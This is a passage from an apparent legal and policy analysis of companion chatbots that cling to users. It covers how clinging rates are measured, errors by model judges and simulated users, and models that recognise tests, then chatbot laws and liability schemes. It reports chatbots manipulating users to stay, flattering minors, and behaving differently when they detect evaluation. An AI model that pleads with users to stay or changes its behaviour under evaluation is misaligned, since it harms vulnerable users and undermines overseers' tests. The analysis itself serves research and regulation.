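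The comparison also doesn't show whether the safer version would have helped the claimant. A user who says goodnight every night would get about 29 clingy replies a year from the first version and 18 from the second, and getting 11 fewer may or may not have affected the user's life.

### How many conversations, and how many people

A small test could easily find 8% and 5% by chance when the two versions behave identically. Experimenters commonly choose a sample large enough to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. They also accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The number needed for each version is then approximately

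*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. For 8% and 5% this gives about 1,055 conversations per version, which a tester can run automatically at little cost.

This assumes the conversations are independent. If a tester runs 20 conversations with each simulated character, those 20 will tend to resemble each other. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them would raise the number of conversations needed to about 3,060.

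Outcomes are much harder to measure because serious harm is rarer. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a gentler design reduced serious dependence from 0.4% of users to 0.3%. To detect that difference, a company would have to randomly assign about 54,700 users to each version. The design broke even at a smaller reduction, to 0.33%. Distinguishing that from no reduction would take about 116,000 users per version, and the two groups together would include almost a quarter of the app's million users.

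People also drop out of long studies. If 63% left, as in Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey, the company would have to start with about 148,000 users per version to finish with 54,700. Comparing average scores on a dependence questionnaire would take fewer people. About 6,300 per version would be enough to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, but an average can miss severe harm to a small minority.

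### Scoring errors

Someone or something also has to decide which replies count as clinging. Most tests now leave this to another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Suppose that it catches 85% of clingy replies and correctly clears 95% of the rest. For the version that really clings 8% of the time, it will report

0.08 × 0.85 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 11.4%,

and for the version that really clings 5% of the time, it will report 9.0%. Both rates are too high, and the gap between the versions shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. The tester now needs about 2,490 conversations per version instead of 1,055. More than half of the replies that the scorer flags in the better version are harmless.

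A tester who knows the scorer's error rates can undo this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend having people label a sample of the replies, using the labels to estimate both error rates, and then calculating

true rate = (reported rate + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1),

where *s* is the share of clingy replies that the scorer catches and *c* is the share of other replies that it clears. In the example, (0.114 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.80 gives back the correct 8%. The answer is only as good as the human labels, though. With 200 labelled harmless replies, uncertainty about *c* alone would leave a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way on each rate, which is more than the difference between the versions.

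That uncertainty mostly cancels if the scorer has the same error rates on both versions, but the rates may differ. A gentler version might say "I loved hearing about your day, sleep well", and a scorer could mistake its warmth for clinging. If the scorer correctly passes only 90% of the gentler version's harmless replies, it will report a clinging rate of 13.75%, compared with 11.4% for the first version, so the safer version will look worse. Correcting both results with the first version's error rates doesn't help, because the gentler version still looks worse, at 10.9% compared with 8%.

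*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same kind of reversal with real models answering exam questions. A correction based on shared error rates made the more accurate model look worse, with apparently high confidence. In a defect case, people should therefore label replies from each version separately, ideally without knowing which version wrote each one.

Scoring errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms then cause most of the error in the measured rate. If a chatbot tells one user in 1,000 to drop their friends, the scorer above would flag about 51 in 1,000.

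A scorer that misses most faults causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that caught about a fifth of the faults in long conversations with a commercial chatbot, and warns that even a score of zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. Those faults arose in transactions rather than relationships. Still, a company that offers a score of zero as proof of safety should have to show that its scorer can find the behaviour.

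### Harm and surrogate measures

A clinging rate measures the chatbot's behaviour, so as evidence of harm to users it is a surrogate measure, an easily measured stand-in for the outcome one cares about. Medicine has long used such measures. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. The agency distinguishes candidate surrogates, which researchers are still evaluating, from those that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit and those that researchers have validated. Blood pressure is a validated surrogate because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

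Improving a plausible surrogate can also cause harm. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to drugs that suppress these beats, to see whether the drugs reduced deaths. *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation* recounts that the drugs suppressed the beats but increased deaths. A company could make a similar mistake by training a companion chatbot to cling less. If the chatbot also became cold, its test score would improve while its most isolated users got lonelier.

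*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* sets out three levels of evidence that agencies commonly look for when they assess medical treatments. The lowest is a plausible mechanism. Chatbot clinging has one, since De Freitas and colleagues showed that manipulative replies to goodbyes keep people talking, and people who stay up talking lose sleep and time with friends.

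The next kind of evidence would be an association in individuals, with users whose chatbots cling more being worse off. There is little direct evidence of this. Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in what users did and said, not for clinging by the chatbot. An association could also be misleading, because a lonely user who talks for longer gives the chatbot more chances to cling.

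The most important evidence comes from randomised trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome. These trials have to show that treatments with a bigger effect on the surrogate also have a bigger effect on the outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which the risk of heart disease and stroke fell in proportion to the fall in blood pressure. It also cites a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a low correlation with survival.

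Nothing similar exists for clinging. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues didn't isolate clinging from other kinds of warmth. On this evidence, a clinging rate is a candidate surrogate for harm, so a high rate is a reason to look for harm but doesn't prove it.

To validate clinging as a predictor of dependence, researchers would need a series of trials that each randomly assign users to one of two versions of a chatbot. Suppose companies ran 12 of these and recorded how much the two versions in each trial differed in clinging, and how much their users differed in dependence six months later. If the trials with the biggest falls in clinging also had the biggest falls in dependence, researchers could estimate the smallest fall in clinging that reliably predicts any fall in dependence. Manyara and colleagues call this the surrogate threshold effect. If it were 4 percentage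 points, a reduction in clinging from 8% to 5% would be too small to count as evidence of less harm.

A company that releases several versions a year could run one of these trials with each release. Making a companion less clingy for a random half of its users would be easier to justify than making it clingier.

Even a validated surrogate may not work for other users or interventions. Manyara and colleagues note that the time before a tumour grows predicts survival better in some cancers than in others, and that how well it does so also depends on the treatment. A clinging score that predicts dependence in adults who chose a companion app might not predict it in teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework. A relationship found by retraining models also might not hold for a company that reduced clinging by removing memory.

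### Simulated users and short tests

Simulated users make large tests affordable, but they don't always react like people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares users' actual next messages with simulated ones in 1,777 real conversations where ChatGPT had clearly disputed or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One simulator built on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. It objected mainly when ChatGPT was wrong, sometimes by correcting the belief it was supposed to hold.

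A simulated user that reacts to disagreement differently from a real one could distort a test of relational behaviour. A real user who believes that only the chatbot understands her may insist on it when the chatbot gently disagrees. A simulator that acts like a fact-checker may drop the belief, so the tester never finds out how the chatbot responds to a user who insists. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users' sensitivity to disagreement, so testers need to check whichever simulator they use. They can use Huang's method of hiding the next user message in a real conversation and comparing it with the one the simulator writes.

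*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 user simulators and finds the simulators too cooperative and lacking in realistic frustration. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also warns that simulated users can make chatbots look better than they are. The error can go the other way in tests of companionship, where Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' simulated users pushed harder than most real people would. Because the direction of the error varies, no standard adjustment will convert a rate measured with simulated users into the rate for real ones.

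If a tester uses the same simulator for both versions, a constant bias cancels out, but not if the simulator reacts unrealistically to only one of them. For example, it might accept a cold reply that would make a lonely person plead for reassurance.

Most tests are also far too short to capture a relationship. Liu and colleagues gave each chatbot a summary of earlier sessions rather than letting it build up its own memory. A companion that accepts goodbyes in the first week might stop doing so after a year of personal conversations. Testers could load long histories or simulate months of conversation to see whether the chatbot's behaviour changes. They would still need real people to measure the harm, because simulated users can't lose sleep or lose touch with friends.

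### Model judges

A model acting as a judge can favour answers from its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare each other's answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's judge supported that family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a balanced panel. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

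Liu and colleagues found a similar bias in their companionship test. Judges favoured models from their own company by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale in English, more than the 0.06 points that separated the top three models. The researchers used a statistical correction to reduce the effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own work.

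A judge model's bias towards its own company's chatbots matters most when a claimant offers a competitor's chatbot as the safer design. If both versions come from one company, that company's judge model may inflate both scores by about the same amount, which distorts the comparison less. The inflated scores would still make a fixed pass mark too easy to reach.

### Models that recognise a test

A chatbot might also behave differently because it can detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. Given one of each, the weakest models would identify the test about 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% by guessing. Within each company's range, newer models did better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that six models represented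 test prompts and real ones differently internally.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being evaluated. But the paper also cites research in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

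A model might cling less if it treats the conversation as a graded test, or more if it treats the user as fictional and so unable to be hurt. Testers can reduce both distortions by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. They should also check whether the results change when the test is less obvious. If a model clings in both obvious and realistic tests, the company will struggle to blame the testing.

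### Withdrawn versions and personal memory

A claimant needs evidence about the chatbot she used, which may no longer exist. A test of GPT-6 Astra shows very little about the retired GPT-4o. Even a test of a current product can be hard to repeat, because companies change models without changing their names. Huang accessed the models through a third-party service and couldn't control which versions were in use.

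Testing the right version isn't always enough, because a chatbot with memory adapts to each user. A new account may have no stored intimate details for the chatbot to use when pleading with a user to stay. The claimant's own chat history is better evidence of what the chatbot said to her than any benchmark. Tests are mainly useful for showing that the behaviour was a general tendency of the design, or that another version would have replied differently.

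For that second purpose, an expert could replay her history through both versions, though the first version will have influenced that history. Li and colleagues had models rewrite the final messages, up to nine of them, in conversations begun by other models, and traces of the original models still affected how judges classified the conversations. The expert should therefore replay the history from several points, including some before the clinging began.

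### What access would help

Preserving each version of a chatbot would solve part of this problem. The company would have to keep the model, its system prompt, its memory settings and a record of when each combination was in use. An independent expert could run the tests on the company's computers under a court's confidentiality order, so the company wouldn't have to hand the model over.

A company's internal test results are the best evidence of what it knew. A claimant needs the dates of the results and the names of the people who received them. The claimant also needs the tests the company abandoned or repeated, because otherwise the company could run ten tests and disclose only the one it passed.

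Chat logs from users who consent would let researchers check whether simulated users behave realistically and whether scorers detect real clinging. Nguyen and colleagues protected chat donors by running the analysis on the researchers' own computers, without sending any conversations to an AI company, and by paraphrasing published excerpts. But volunteers may differ from other users, so a regulator might also need totals from the company that cover all users.

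None of these would show whether a safer version makes people better off. For that, researchers need the company's experiments on its users, such as the holdouts that Chapman and colleagues recommend. If the company recorded who got which version, researchers could compare late-night use, attempts to delete the app and answers to a later survey. Few outsiders could recruit 54,700 people per version, but a large chatbot company could do it with a small fraction of its users.

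### Getting the evidence into court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about a morning-sickness drug, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable and relevant before a jury hears it. Judges can consider whether others can test the method, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether the field accepts it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

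California's equivalent comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Under that test, a judge excludes an expert's opinion if it is speculative, if experts couldn't reasonably rely on the material behind it, or if that material doesn't support the reasoning. The Los Angeles County Superior Court applied the test in September 2025, when the social media companies tried to exclude 11 experts on whether their platforms can harm children. Judge Kuhl allowed 10 to testify, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025), which describes the test as similar to *Daubert*.

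Kuhl's ruling discusses two earlier California cases that suggest how judges might treat chatbot research. In one, *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked that exhaust to that cancer. An appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that experts may combine several kinds of incomplete evidence and that the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose because the research is unfinished.

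In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), by contrast, the courts excluded the opinion of an expert who claimed that a diabetes drug causes heart failure. He relied on a single randomised trial. The trial's researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and he admitted that it could have been chance. He also disregarded human studies that had found no link.

A court would probably accept a benchmark score as evidence of how often a particular version shows clingy behaviour, if an expert can explain the method, give the scorer's error rates and show that the test resembles the way the claimant used the chatbot. INTIMA uses single messages, so its scores would be a poor match for a case about a year of nightly conversations. For a defect claim, the expert would also have to show that the test compared the two versions fairly.

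The score alone should fail as proof of harm. An expert who concluded from a 40% clinging rate that the chatbot caused a claimant's depression would be making what *Sargon* calls a "leap of logic". An expert who relied only on Kirk and colleagues' trial would have a problem like the one in *Onglyza*, because the trial found early signs of dependence but no effect on emotional health. Claimants in California have a better option under *Garner*. An expert could combine the test results with several trials and research on sleep and isolation to argue that clinging can cause depression, then use the claimant's chat history and medical records to argue that it did so in her case.

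It is less clear what happens if a party offers a model judge's scores without an expert to defend them. Proposed federal Rule 707 would hold such machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony (text in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*). In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) told its parent committee that it had revised the rule and was not yet recommending action. For now, a claimant who wants a jury to rely on a benchmark would be wise to bring someone who can explain it.

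## Which standard for which rule or remedy

Lawsuits begin after a chatbot has allegedly hurt someone. Legislatures can act earlier, and several have passed laws on companion chatbots since 2025. Most of these laws combine intent, behaviour and outcome, sometimes in a single sentence. Working out what a regulator or an injured user would have to prove helps show which standard a law actually applies.

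### What the laws require someone to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. A regulator has to show that:

1. the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
2. these have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
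3. somebody therefore takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken; and
4. the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break the ban without wanting to distort anyone's behaviour, because of the "or" in the second requirement. The Act's introductory text states that the company doesn't have to intend the harm, even though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The European Commission's guidelines also say that a system can learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without its maker intending it.

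The harm requirement is the bigger obstacle. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the most effective response to a goodbye kept people chatting for about 80 seconds longer, which isn't significant harm. A regulator would have to show that such delays, repeated over a year, are likely to cause significant harm, and there is little evidence about that yet.

Washington State's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight manipulative techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to keep away from minors. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, which an investigator could find in transcripts.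 Another is excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Transcripts would show the praise but not what anyone designed it to do. A court could avoid this problem by reading "designed to" as a description of what the praise tends to do.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on the same day, makes a similar distinction. It covers rewards or affirmations only if they are given "with the purpose of" reinforcing behaviour or maximising time spent, but it covers simulated loneliness in response to a goodbye regardless of purpose. In both states, companies only have to take reasonable measures, so a single plea to stay doesn't prove a violation. This makes the laws closer to a negligence standard than a list of banned behaviours suggests.

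Intent can also matter because of how a law defines a companion. The New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems "designed to simulate" a human-like relationship, as Oregon's law does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with some exceptions. Nobody designed the assistant in Case B to be a companion, so its maker could argue that the New York and Oregon laws don't apply to it. OpenAI could make the same argument by citing its statement that ChatGPT isn't designed to replace human relationships. This argument would be much less likely to succeed in California. The California Broadband & Video Association, a trade group, calls California's definition too broad and recommends New York's, according to an analysis of another chatbot bill by the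 California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

New York and California both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but they enforce it differently. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company without the protocol, even if nobody was hurt. A Californian who sues under SB 243 must have suffered an "injury in fact", and can then recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Neither law restricts clinging by chatbots. Morgan Lewis warns in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) that companies following California's law should not assume they comply with the newer Washington and Oregon laws, which have stronger bans on manipulative engagement.

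California went further for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law requires risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and measures to stop chatbots encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). It also limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day.

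The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysed an earlier version of the bill, which defined sycophancy as validating a user's desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Under that wording, a prosecutor who couldn't prove that the company meant to optimize engagement could instead prove that the flattery had that effect. The version also defined psychological harm as severe, foreseeable harm "to a reasonable child". That definition would be less strict on companies than injury law, under which a company that injures an unusually fragile child can owe full compensation.

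Two other bills relied on behaviour alone. Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064, which would have banned offering minors a companion "foreseeably capable" of behaviours such as encouraging self-harm. It is hard to prove that any chatbot is incapable of a behaviour, so the bill could have banned nearly all of them. New York's S9051B would ban companions from flattering minors or implying a relationship with them, according to Fox Rothschild. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which supports the bill, says penalties would be up to $25,000 per violation. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that the bill had passed both houses and still needed the governor's approval. The state's Business Council objects that it would effectively keep minors off essential tools. The objection has some force if a single flattering reply counts as a violation,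 because even the best models sometimes flatter people.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive services that combined all three standards. Providers would be barred from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would have to let users leave easily, assess users' dependence, and intervene when it became serious. The duty to assess and intervene is based on effects, but providers could carry it out only by monitoring intimate conversations, with detectors that may be wrong about most of the people they flag.

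Two bills in the US Congress would apply different standards. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it risks drawing minors into sexual conduct or encouraging suicide. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective designs. Neither appears to have become law, since Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published on 30 November, notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them.

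| Rule | State of mind | Behaviour or safeguards | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "Purposefully" manipulative techniques, but no intent to harm | Techniques that distort decisions | Significant harm or its likelihood |
| California, SB 243 | For some duties, knowledge that the user is a minor | Missing notice or suicide protocol | Injury in fact |
| New York, 2025 law | "Designed to simulate" a relationship | Missing notice or suicide protocol | None |
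| Washington, rules for minors | Knowledge that the user is a minor, unless the chatbot is directed to minors; "designed to" for three techniques | No reasonable measures against the techniques | None for the attorney general; injury to business or property for a private claimant |
| Oregon, rules for minors | Reason to believe the user is a minor; "purpose" for rewards | No reasonable measures against the behaviour | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact |
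| GUARD Act, criminal part | Knowledge or recklessness | A chatbot that poses the specified risk | None |
| AI LEAD Act, design claims | No intent | Defective design | Injury |

Washington enforces its chatbot law through its Consumer Protection Act, which lets private claimants recover for injury to "business or property". Under that Act, a teenager could perhaps recover the price of a subscription that a chatbot pressured her into buying, but she would need an ordinary injury claim to seek compensation for depression.

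### The case for dividing the work

Legislators could use each standard for a different purpose instead of mixing them in each law. Rules on chatbot behaviour would apply before a chatbot hurts anyone, defect or negligence law would determine compensation, and the developer's intent would determine punishment.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives a general argument for using both rules and lawsuits. Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because the prospect of paying damages makes companies use what they know. Lawsuits work badly when a company can't afford to pay for all the harm it does, or when victims are unlikely to sue. There are reasons to use both for companion chatbots, since their makers hold the data but much of the harm may be too small or too hard to trace for anyone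 to sue over.

Some companies also can't pay damages. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney is opening the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. The technology may outlast the company, which injured users could otherwise have sued. A rule that stops harmful behaviour before release doesn't depend on whether the company can pay damages years later.

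The harm done by a mistaken decision also depends on the remedy. If a regulator wrongly bans a harmless way of saying goodbye, the company has to retrain its model and users lose a little enjoyment, so evidence of probable harm can be enough to justify a ban. Compensation takes money from one party to repair another's injury, so it should require proof that the chatbot caused the injury, but it need not require proof that the company was to blame. Punishment goes beyond repair and condemns the company, which is hard to justify if nobody there knew about the danger.

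Parts of California's approach already follow this pattern. The June version of SB 1119 set civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffered actual harm could sue separately for damages.

The remedies also depend on evidence from different times. Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* that Florida sought an emergency court order against OpenAI in September 2026. An injunction controls what a company does next, so the current ChatGPT's behaviour matters more than the retired GPT-4o's. To award compensation, a court needs evidence about the version the injured person used, and to impose punishment, it needs evidence of what managers knew when they released that version or left it in use.

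Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also wants legislation against companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the proposal includes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. News From The States quotes Uthmeier asking of executives, "What intentionality was there? How aware were they". Those are good questions to ask before fining a company, but payments to victims and outside monitoring needn't depend on the answers.

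In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Clay Calvert (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that Florida's suit against OpenAI can't be ignored whether or not it succeeds. Calvert says it probably gives other claimants a playbook and signals to lawmakers which "purported problems" they might ban. If that is right, a suit that fails because nobody can prove intent or causation could still lead to a useful behaviour rule. But a complaint gives one side's allegations, and lawmakers should want test results before they base a ban on it.

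### The case for a single standard

People who want to punish only intentional wrongdoing can object that the divided scheme gives a careful company too many ways to be held liable. It could pass every test and mean its users well, and still owe damages for a defect nobody had noticed. A company deciding whether to serve lonely people would want clearer assurance that it won't be liable if it acts honestly. Deliberate deception is already illegal under fraud and consumer protection law, and Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* argues that current laws might already cover some of what new chatbot rules target.

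This objection is more persuasive for adults, who can choose a companion knowing the risks. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticises attempts to use the law in response to adults' reports of delusions and trauma after long conversations with ChatGPT. But adults can't give informed consent to a risk the company hasn't disclosed or hasn't looked for. Under an intent-only rule, the users in Case B would bear all the harm from a training choice they had no part in.

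Others would make companies pay for all the harm they cause, without writing rules about behaviour. Shavell gave one of the best arguments for this in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to do less of a risky activity. For example, a companion chatbot might meet every standard of care but still harm one user for every million hours of conversation. If the company doubles the time people spend with it, the number of harmed users doubles too. Strict liability would make the company pay for each of them, which would give it a reason to consider whether the extra hours are worth it.

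That is an advantage for products whose harm may grow with use, but only if the payments are proportionate to the harm. Many people harmed by a companion chatbot will never sue. A behaviour rule can cover the harms that no one sues over.

### A duty of care or a duty of loyalty

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. These companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to withdraw, and that companies kept only about half of the AI safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It adds that companies have strong incentives to increase engagement. According to leaked documents, Meta trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and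 user retention".

In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it didn't reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a legally required risk assessment would probably have caught this before release. That is plausible for crisis referrals, which testers can count, but tests before release would be much less likely to catch dependence that takes months to develop.

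A duty of care wouldn't cover everyone who gets hurt. In Case C the company took precautions, so it would probably owe nothing. Lawmakers also have to decide how much a careless company should pay. Xinhua reports that under another California law Newsom signed in September, a large social media platform that fails to use ordinary care and injures a child can owe three times the child's actual damages or $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child), whichever is more. If only one injured child in three ever brings a successful claim, triple damages make the company pay for roughly the harm it did, even though they look like punishment without intent.

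In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data. It would prohibit a company from designing its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust it, which a duty of care may not do. Lawyers and trustees already owe similar duties. A companion app invites more trust than most websites, since users tell it about their marriages and their fears.

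Under such a duty, a claimant could challenge the conflict of interest directly. A company could be disloyal if it rewarded its model for keeping users online when its own research showed that they wanted to spend less time there, even if it had met industry standards of care and no user had become ill. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to harm users.

Lina Khan and David Pozen point out in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests can conflict with users'. A loyal company would also have to decide what is best for each user. The widower who likes a long evening chat might disagree with an app that decides he would be better off going out more. A narrower duty would avoid much of this difficulty by barring companies from using people's confidences to stop them leaving and from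 training a model to increase use that people say they regret.

### The divided scheme in Cases A to D

The table applies where lawmakers have limited clinging by chatbots for adults as well as minors. Washington and Oregon limit it only for minors, so an adult there would have to rely on injury law or general consumer protection law.

| Case | Behaviour rule | Compensation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
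| A | No violation | None, as nobody is hurt | None |
| B | Violation | Owed to users whom the clinging harmed, if it was a defect or resulted from negligence | None, unless someone senior knew of the danger |
| C | No violation | Probably none, as there is no clear defect or carelessness | None |
| D | Violation, unless users asked for clinging | Owed to users whom the clinging harmed, if it was a defect or resulted from negligence | Possible if managers knew of the harm and kept the clinging |

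It may seem wrong that the company in Case A escapes entirely when only its incompetence protected users. A duty to assess risks would help. From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *SB 1119* requires a company to assess child-safety risks before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. If that duty applied to adults too, the company in Case A would have to assess its next attempt, and a regulator could ask why it was training for attachment.

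Case B shows how the parts can support each other. In many American states, breaking a safety statute is negligence or evidence of it, at least when someone suffers the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. An injured user could point to the violation instead of having to establish what a careful company would have done. She would still have to prove that the clinging harmed her. Obeying the statute usually doesn't protect a company from a claim, and the California Legislature expressly made the duties in SB 243 additional to those under other laws.

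The user in Case C fares worst under the scheme, because they are hurt and get nothing. A compensation fund could pay them without a finding that the chatbot was defective.

### A persona that a user wrote

Suppose a man writes a character on a companion app, a jealous girlfriend who can't bear it when he logs off. He shares the character, and 40,000 people start chatting with her. One of them, a 16-year-old, stops sleeping properly.

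Washington and Oregon place their duties on the operator, which the Washington State Legislature defines as whoever "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot. That clearly covers the company that runs the app. A court would probably look to that company rather than to the man who made the character available, because he doesn't run the system. The lists of banned techniques contain no exception for characters that users wrote or asked for. If the company knows that the teenager is a minor, it has to take reasonable measures against the girlfriend's pleas, whoever wrote them.

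Compensation should depend more on who was hurt. The man knew exactly what the character would do because he asked for it, so a jury might reasonably assign him much of the responsibility for his own late nights. The teenager found the character on a list of popular ones. If the app ranked it highly because people spent hours with it, the company contributed to the teenager's harm in a way the man didn't. The teenager could also argue for a safer design in which every character, however jealous, stops the role-play when someone says they need to sleep.

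For punishment, the man's intent shouldn't count as the company's, because the company has millions of characters on its app and may know nothing about this one. That changes if a moderator reviews a complaint about the character and leaves her up, or if someone at the company chooses to feature her.

The case for a rule is weaker when an adult keeps the character private. The main Washington duty that would still affect the girlfriend is to take reasonable measures to prevent her from claiming to be human. This might annoy her author, who may have written her as human. An app could probably satisfy both him and the law by letting her be human in the story but answering honestly when he sincerely asks whether she is.

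### An open-weight model that someone else altered

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can run and further train the models. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that begs users to stay in 4% of goodbyes. A small company retrains it on romantic dialogue, which raises the rate to 40%, and sells it as a companion. A user becomes dependent on it and loses her job.

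A behaviour rule should apply to the small company, because it chose the new training data and put the companion on sale. The state laws do this by regulating operators. Requiring the original developer to keep every altered copy within the limit would be close to banning open weights, because a model can learn bad behaviour with little training. The small model that Williams and colleagues trained began encouraging self-destructive users within a few rounds.

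American product law takes the same approach to compensation. Under section 402A, a seller is liable only if it expects the product to reach the user without substantial change, and the product does. The AI LEAD Act, as introduced, would treat a company that substantially modifies a system as its developer. European law similarly makes someone who substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer.

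It is hard to decide when a change is substantial. An expert could run the original and modified models on the same conversations. If begging rose from 4% to 40%, that would show that most of the problem came from the small company. If the original already begged at 35%, the small company mainly passed on an existing fault, and the developer should share the cost. A company that only adds a system prompt hasn't changed the weights, but it has still created the dangerous product if its instructions make a reserved model beg.

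The developer could deserve punishment if it knew about the companion and helped build it, or if it advertised its model as ideal for making users unable to leave. Knowing only that someone will misuse the weights shouldn't be enough, just as it isn't for a company that sells kitchen knives.

This can leave injured users without a remedy, because the small company may be anonymous, abroad or broke, and the developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Requiring companies that sell companions to carry insurance would give injured users someone to claim from, and app stores could refuse to list companies without it. Neither measure would cover people who run the altered model on their home computers, but they would usually have chosen the model themselves.

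### Rewards for not measuring

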